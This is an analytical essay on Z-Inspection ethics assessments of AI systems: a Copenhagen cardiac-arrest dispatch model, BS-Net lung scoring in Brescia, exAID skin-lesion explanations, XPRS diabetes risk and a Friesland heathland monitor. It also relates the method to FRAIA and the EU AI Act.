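| Tension | Values in conflict | What the assessors had in mind | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET1 | Autonomy and accuracy | The AI might do better or worse without a human dispatcher | True |
| ET2 | Privacy and accuracy | More data improves the model but exposes more people | True |
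| ET3 | Autonomy and quality of services | Patients or callers may have a right to consent | In practice |
| ET4 | Fairness and accuracy | Good average results may hide discrimination | True |
| ET5 | Safety and efficiency | False alarms can lead to wrong interventions | True |
| ET6 | Accuracy and explainability | A model that people can understand may perform worse | True |
| ET7 | Security and accessibility | Protection against attack may limit openness | True |
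| ET8 | Utility and economic interests | The system should improve care without disrupting work | True |
| ET9 | Safety and convenience | Clinical trials protect patients but cost time and money | True |

Zicari and colleagues cite the 2019 report by Whittlestone and colleagues for these classes but define them differently. In the assessment, a true dilemma is a tension that any AI system for the same problem would face, while a dilemma in practice comes from the features of one particular system. A false dilemma is one that a standard technical procedure would resolve. The first two classes are therefore distinguished by how many systems share the tension instead of whether anyone could remove it. These criteria can give different results, because a shortage of data might affect every system and still be fixable.

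In ET4, the assessors attribute the possible discrimination to "ethnic and gender bias in the training data". If that is the cause, better data should reduce the discrimination, so the tension is a dilemma in practice as the 2019 report defines it. It doesn't seem to be a true dilemma by the assessors' own definition either, since the training data are a feature of this particular system.

The Copenhagen region has only about 1,200 cardiac arrests a year, so recordings of arrests in a given minority language must be scarce for any developer there. Developers could collect calls for longer or from other cities if they had the time, money and permission. A harder conflict might remain if some accents were still difficult to transcribe with the extra recordings. To catch the same share of arrests among those callers as among others, the system would need a lower threshold for them and would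 produce more false alarms. Nobody has shown that the Copenhagen system has this problem.

The assessors' advice also implies that the problem is fixable. They recommend retraining the model on data that represent the whole population, which they expect to improve its performance with dialects and non-native speakers. Alternatively, the system could warn dispatchers when a call is unlike its training data. That wouldn't help these callers, but it would stop dispatchers from taking the absence of an alert as reassurance.

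"Dilemma in practice" is therefore the better label for ET4. The mistake did little harm because the team recommended technical work anyway, but an owner who saw only the label could have concluded that explaining the trade-off was enough. ET9's label also looks wrong, because the cost and duration of trials are practical constraints, and this system had already gone through a trial.

### What the assessment left undone

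The July 2021 paper covers the scenario, the issues and the mapping, but not the verification of claims. The team planned to verify the claims using the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework and the ALTAI web tool, revise its list of issues, and publish the final results in a second paper. No such paper seems to have appeared. Zicari's later slides still show only a preliminary recommendation, followed by an otherwise blank slide headed "Monitoring". In 2022, several members of the team referred to the July 2021 paper as the report of the assessment.

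The paper makes five preliminary recommendations. The team advised the emergency service to improve the training data, involve callers and patients, explain the model's alerts to dispatchers, study how the dispatchers' questions affect the model's accuracy, and check with the authorities whether the system needed certification as a medical device. The system was not certified, and Zicari and colleagues expected that it would need to be under a new European regulation that applied from 26 May 2021, six weeks before their paper came out.

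The recommendation on explanations was the least well prepared. The assessors proposed showing dispatchers what led to an alert, such as particular words, "tone of voice, or breath sounds". But by their own account, the final model uses only the words, so tone and breathing could not explain its output. They also state that the trial showed an important lack of trust, but the trial did not measure trust. Hildt, who co-wrote the assessment, points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that no empirical study has examined why dispatchers did not follow the alerts. Hildt considers distrust, poor training and the number of false alarms all plausible reasons.

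### The follow-up on explainability

Some of the team returned to this recommendation in *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022). They compared two possible futures for the Copenhagen system, one in which it stays a black box and one in which it explains its alerts. They drew on the assessment's workshops and earlier research, and did not test any explanations on dispatchers.

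Trust in a black box would have to rest on its results alone, shown in rigorous trials that covered all the dialects and accents in Denmark. But a trial can succeed only if dispatchers act on the alerts, and they have little reason to do so until a trial has shown that the alerts help. Amann and colleagues suggest a training module that explains the existing evidence and how to respond to an alert, and that is open to the dispatchers' criticism.

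In the second future, the system would highlight the words that contributed most to an alert. A dispatcher could then notice an important remark they had dismissed earlier, or see that the alert rested on something irrelevant. One method, LIME, can produce such explanations by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original model's behaviour around a single case, without access to the original's internal workings. But the imitation may be inaccurate, and the dispatcher has only seconds to read the explanation. Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which a more transparent model made it harder for people to notice its mistakes. They would therefore require separate validation of the explanations as well as clinical trials of the system.

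They conclude that the need for explanations depends on the system, its users and the setting, and they oppose both a general legal requirement for explainability and a ban on particular types of algorithm. In the Copenhagen case, they argue that without validated explanations the dispatcher can only obey or ignore the alert, so the system drives the decision instead of supporting it.

This last argument is too strong. In the protocol that Amann and colleagues describe, a dispatcher who sees an alert asks again about consciousness and breathing. The answers are new evidence, so an alert can be useful even if the system doesn't explain it. Amann and colleagues also write that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts, but in the trial the dispatchers who saw them missed only 22 of 318 real arrests. Most of the alerts were false, and dispatchers were right to ignore those. Explanations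 might help dispatchers dismiss false alarms faster, but the trial suggests they could do little to improve recognition of arrests that the model has flagged.

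## Four later assessments: lung scans, skin lesions, heathland and diabetes risk

About 30 people worked on the Copenhagen assessment. More than 40 worked on a later assessment of a program that rates lung damage in COVID-19 patients, and they struggled to combine their findings. Two other teams advised developers whose tools were unfinished, and another examined a Dutch province's system for monitoring heathland.

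### Lung damage in Brescia

In March 2020, COVID-19 overwhelmed the public hospital in Brescia, in northern Italy. Its doctors relied mainly on chest X-rays to judge lung damage. X-rays show less than CT scans, but staff can take them at the bedside. The radiologists recorded the damage as a Brixia score, dividing each lung into three zones and rating each zone from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 18.

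Engineers and radiologists at the University of Brescia then built BS-Net, a program that estimates this score. They used 4,703 X-rays from one month of the first wave, which the hospital's roughly 50 radiologists had scored in their normal work. BS-Net locates the lungs in the image, aligns them and scores each zone. It also displays a confidence value and a map of the areas that most affected the score. To make the map, it blanks out small patches of the image and measures how much the score changes.

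The hospital began using BS-Net experimentally in December 2020. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) reports that three radiologists from outside the hospital assessed the system and found that it outlined the lungs accurately and fitted easily into a radiologist's work. But it could not distinguish a collapsed area of lung from a consolidated one, where fluid or other material has replaced the air, because both look denser on an X-ray. A shallow breath also changes the score, which makes BS-Net unreliable for following one patient over time. The score is not specific to COVID-19, so the doctor has to know the diagnosis already.

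In an early version of BS-Net, radiologists entered their own score before they saw the program's. They asked to see the program's score sooner, and the hospital made this the default. The outside radiologists agreed that this saved time but warned that it could bias radiologists, especially junior ones. The developers wanted BS-Net to catch the mistakes of tired radiologists, which it is less likely to do if they start from its score.

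Allahabadi and colleagues also asked whether a pandemic justifies lower standards. They suggested comparing a program like BS-Net with exhausted doctors in an overloaded hospital, where "better than average" performance might be good enough. That comparison is reasonable for March 2020, but the argument was already weaker by the time the hospital installed BS-Net, because the extreme overload of the first wave had not returned when they wrote. The program had processed more than 19,000 X-rays by mid-April 2021, and radiologists used its special form for only a fraction of them.

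### Merging more than 50 issues

The Brescia team split into eight working groups, which together raised more than 50 issues. Vetter and colleagues say that a team can consolidate fewer than about ten issues by hand. With 50, no one person could keep track of them all. The "mappers", who had to merge the issues, first sorted them by key requirement. This didn't work, because the working groups had assigned similar issues to very different requirements.

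For example, a radiologist might write that junior doctors will copy the displayed score, and file the problem under technical robustness and safety because it leads to errors. An ethicist might describe the same problem as a loss of independent judgement and file it under human agency and oversight. Anyone who sorted the issues by requirement would then separate these two descriptions.

The team therefore built a language-processing tool that compared the descriptions themselves. Such tools typically convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then group the texts with similar numbers. The mappers used the resulting clusters as a starting point for discussion and agreed on the final list by consensus. Vetter and colleagues say the clusters were imperfect but made the task much simpler, though they had tried the tool in only one case.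 An issue noticed by a single expert may not fall into any cluster, so the mappers still need to read the descriptions left out of the clusters.

After this experience, Vetter and colleagues recommended teams of 10 to 20 people. A smaller team may lack important expertise, while a larger one spends too much time on communication. Their example team has 15 members: a lead, a rapporteur, two representatives of the owner, three experts in the field of use, three technical experts, one representative of the users, two ethicists and two lawyers. It does not include a representative of the people affected, although they otherwise require one.

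Mapping issues to the seven key requirements, as they advise, may make each expert's task easier, but it wouldn't have stopped the groups in Brescia from disagreeing about the requirements themselves.

### Would another team find the same problems?

If a radiologist and an ethicist classify the same problem differently, the result of an assessment depends partly on who takes part. Vetter and colleagues see this as a strength. According to the Interoperable Europe Portal, a team's composition may leave some ethical questions underrepresented, and the remedy is broad participation.

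The reply is a convincing reason to have several professions on one team. It matters little whether the owner finds the copying problem under "robustness" or "human agency", as long as somebody noticed it. But the reply doesn't show that a second team, with equally varied members, would notice the same problems or consider the same ones serious. Having two teams assess the same system separately and compare their lists would test this directly, but none of the assessments described here did so. Broad participation is also hard to reconcile with a limit of 20 people.

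### A dispute about skin cancer

In experiments, neural networks have matched or outperformed dermatologists at recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in magnified images. Doctors rarely use these networks, partly because the networks don't explain their results. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) designed an add-on called exAID to provide explanations. It estimates whether the network has detected features that dermatologists already look for, such as streaks or a blue-white veil. It then generates a short explanation and highlights the features in the image.

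*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, published in 2021, describes how 35 experts joined DFKI's engineers for three online workshops while the project was still in its early design phase. The experts first asked whether the system was really needed. Two dermatologists on the team wanted a tool that would spare patients unnecessary operations, because doctors remove roughly 6 to 22 lesions for every melanoma they find. They also favoured early detection, since an untreated melanoma becomes more likely to spread, and considered a small excision a minor harm.

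The team's experts in evidence-based medicine objected that some melanomas would never harm the patient. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. The diagnosis is correct, but the patient gains nothing from it and has to live with having had cancer. The experts cited an Australian estimate that 54% of melanoma diagnoses in women and 58% in men in 2012 were overdiagnoses. Doctors can't reliably identify the harmless melanomas before removing them, so a more sensitive program might find more cancers without preventing any deaths.

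Survival rates can rise even when just as many people die. Suppose doctors find 100 dangerous melanomas and 80 of the patients survive. If a new program also finds 100 harmless ones, 180 of 200 patients survive and the survival rate rises from 80% to 90%, but 20 people still die. The evidence-based medicine experts therefore wanted to judge detection by mortality. A patient representative added that only the patient can say whether a harm is small.

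The team used the Claims, Arguments and Evidence method, treating the system's aim as a claim and writing down the arguments on each side. This didn't settle the medical dispute, but DFKI redefined the system's main aim, although the paper doesn't state the new one. The engineers had not considered overdiagnosis before, and the team concluded that they had to address it before deployment. The chance to redefine a system's aim is the clearest benefit of assessing it early, since engineers can change a prototype's purpose much more easily than that of a product in daily use.

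The team's test for harm doesn't fully account for the dispute. It compares the program's false positives and false negatives with those of current practice, using laboratory examination of the removed tissue as the reference. The program passes if it does better on both measures and fails if it does worse on both. A mixed result requires a judgement about how serious each error is. But laboratory examination can't show which melanomas would have stayed harmless. A program that found more of them would appear to miss fewer cancers, so it could pass the test while increasing overdiagnosis.

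The experts also disagreed about skin colour. The training images included no darker skin, so the team restricted the system to the three lightest of the six types on a standard scale. Some argued that the focus on light skin could be fair, because melanoma is 20 to 30 times less common in black people than in white people. Others pointed out that black patients are more likely to die of it, often after a late diagnosis. The team left the question open. The difference in frequency might justify developing the tool for light skin first, but not using it untested on patients with dark skin.

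### Genetic risk of diabetes

The second co-design case concerned XPRS, a tool from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. The risk comes from hundreds or thousands of small genetic variants. A polygenic risk score adds up the variants' estimated effects, each multiplied by the number of copies the person carries (0, 1 or 2).

A doctor who sees only the total can't tell which genes produced it. XPRS divides the score among genes and variants with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. When the score is a simple sum, a variant's share is its effect per copy multiplied by the difference between the person's number of copies and the average. If a variant adds 0.1 per copy and people carry 0.6 copies on average, its share for someone with two copies is 0.14.

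*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* reports on the work of three groups, one covering medicine, one technology, and one ethics, law and human rights. Five of its 16 authors, including Zicari, belong to the same graduate school as the researchers who developed XPRS. Co-design requires developers and assessors to work closely together, but this also means the assessment was not an outside inspection.

The medical group found that the developers had not specified who would use the tool, at what point in a patient's care, or for which decisions. Its explanations could be correct, but a doctor with a few minutes per patient would have little use for a detailed genetic chart. Patients might mistake a high score for a diagnosis, or conclude from a low one that they could ignore their weight. Nobody had tested whether doctors could explain the risk better with XPRS than without it.

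The developers had trained XPRS on Korean and Japanese data and checked it on East Asian participants in a British database. The assessors wanted it to warn users when a patient's ancestry fell outside these groups. Even for Koreans, the score might be less accurate in ordinary clinics, because people who volunteer for genetic research differ from typical patients. The technical group placed XPRS at level 5 to 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which meant it wasn't ready for clinical use.

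According to the medical group, the assessment mainly changed the design priorities. Explanation was to become a central design goal, with separate versions for doctors and patients and a clear account of the uncertainty. The group also recommended showing genetic risk beside conventional risk factors, including ones patients can change. This advice is useful but is weaker evidence of influence than DFKI's decision to redefine its system's aim.

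The case also extended the method's treatment of law. The team considered Korea's AI Basic Act and its rules on data protection, medical services and medical devices. It combined Z-Inspection with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's procedure for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The team used European ideas of trustworthiness in Korea because the Korean government had made trustworthy AI part of its own strategy in 2021. The team identified relevant legal rules and questions but did not check whether XPRS complied with the law.

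### Heathland in Friesland

A Z-Inspection team had already combined the process with a rights assessment in the Netherlands. The province of Friesland must by law monitor its nature reserves. Ecologists map the vegetation by hand only once every 10 or 12 years (the assessment report gives both figures), so the province hired a company to develop a faster system. The system uses satellite images to estimate how far two grasses have spread into heather. The grasses thrive when nitrogen pollution settles on the soil, so their spread indicates damage.

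*Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot, which ran from May 2022 to January 2023. The team had a technical group, an ecological group and a group for ethics and fundamental rights. Unlike the assessors in Copenhagen, the technical group had access to the code and data. The company answered questions in interviews but did not join the team.

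According to the Interoperable Europe Portal, the technical group found that the system was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for human-made maps. There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Ecologists often give one label to a large patch of land, while the system labels 10-metre squares, so some of the human "errors" may come from coarser maps. The developers also used an easy test of agreement, in which the system matched the ecologists if both put the grass cover on the same side of 50%. An estimate of 5% would therefore count as agreeing with an ecologist's estimate of 35%.

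Boonstra and colleagues also warn that the developers put neighbouring areas into the training and test data, which may have inflated the results. The figures don't show how much the AI itself contributed, because the province was switching from fieldwork to satellites at the same time. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to run a simpler program without AI on the same images.

The assessors concluded that the prototype wasn't ready to deploy. They placed it at readiness level 6, meaning the developers had tested it under realistic conditions but not in actual operation. There were few training areas, and experts had picked them for their closeness to moorland, so the system might fail elsewhere in the province. The labels were older than many of the images, and nobody could properly check recent results until the next manual survey. For that survey, the technical group recommended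 that one ecologist map the land without seeing the system's output and another check the output directly.

The ecologists on the team found that the system tended to underestimate the spread of grass, and doubted that two species were enough to indicate nitrogen damage. The ethics group called the system a black box. It found no direct threat to privacy, because the technical group had shared its finding that each pixel covered at least 10 metres, too coarse to identify a person. The ethics group was more concerned about farmers, who might face stricter rules if officials relied on the maps.

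For the rights assessment, the Friesland team used the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A government body can use FRAIA when considering a new algorithm or evaluating an existing one (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024, *FRAIA in action*). It groups rights under four headings: the person, freedom, equality and fair procedure. Its section on rights has seven steps, but the team used the questions from only two of them because Z-Inspection covered much of the rest.

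The team used FRAIA's systematic list of rights to ask which rights the system might protect as well as which it might infringe. For example, better monitoring could support the right to a healthy environment. Z-Inspection added technical evidence and a broader discussion of what the province ought to do. Boonstra and colleagues conclude that the two methods strengthen each other, but the pilot can't show how well FRAIA would have worked alone, since the team didn't complete it separately.

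### Audits, the AI Act and the problem of scale

Neither the Dutch nor the Korean assessment certified that a system was legal. Floridi and colleagues published capAI in 2022 to help organisations check whether a system complies with the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Like Z-Inspection, capAI covers the whole life of a system and calls for evidence. But it starts from a particular set of legal requirements, while a Z-Inspection team's search for problems is more open-ended.

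The open approach has a drawback besides the lack of a standard checklist. Vetter and colleagues say that Z-Inspection is neutral between rival theories of justice, such as those that judge outcomes and those that judge procedures. A team can report that a system makes more errors for one group and that patients never gave consent, but the method doesn't determine which problem is worse.

The AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk systems, many of which resemble the expert group's guidelines. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. An organisation could use a Z-Inspection's findings in that assessment, but it would still have to meet the legal requirement.

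Vetter and colleagues argue that Z-Inspection complements the EU AI Act because the law may never require anyone to consider whether AI is the right solution. The skin-lesion team began with that question, which a company could ignore while satisfying every rule on documentation and accuracy. Supporters also make a weaker argument, that the Act concentrates on checks before deployment, whereas a Z-Inspection team can also assess a system already in use. This overstates the difference, since Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

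The method is hard to apply to a large number of systems. The Friesland pilot covered one prototype, took about nine months and produced a report with 24 authors. By comparison, the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in action* (2024) reports that public bodies applied FRAIA to 15 algorithms between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. The initiative hopes to speed up its process, partly with language tools like the one from Brescia. Such tools can help merge issues faster, but experts would still have to attend the workshops, study the evidence and write the reports.

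Boonstra and colleagues therefore recommend Z-Inspection mainly for high-risk systems, and the initiative plans guidance on when a simpler method is enough. Someone would still have to judge the risk before choosing a method, and the risk can change with how the system is used. The Friesland system posed little danger when used to map grass. If officials began using its maps to decide which farms could get a permit, it would need a much more thorough assessment.
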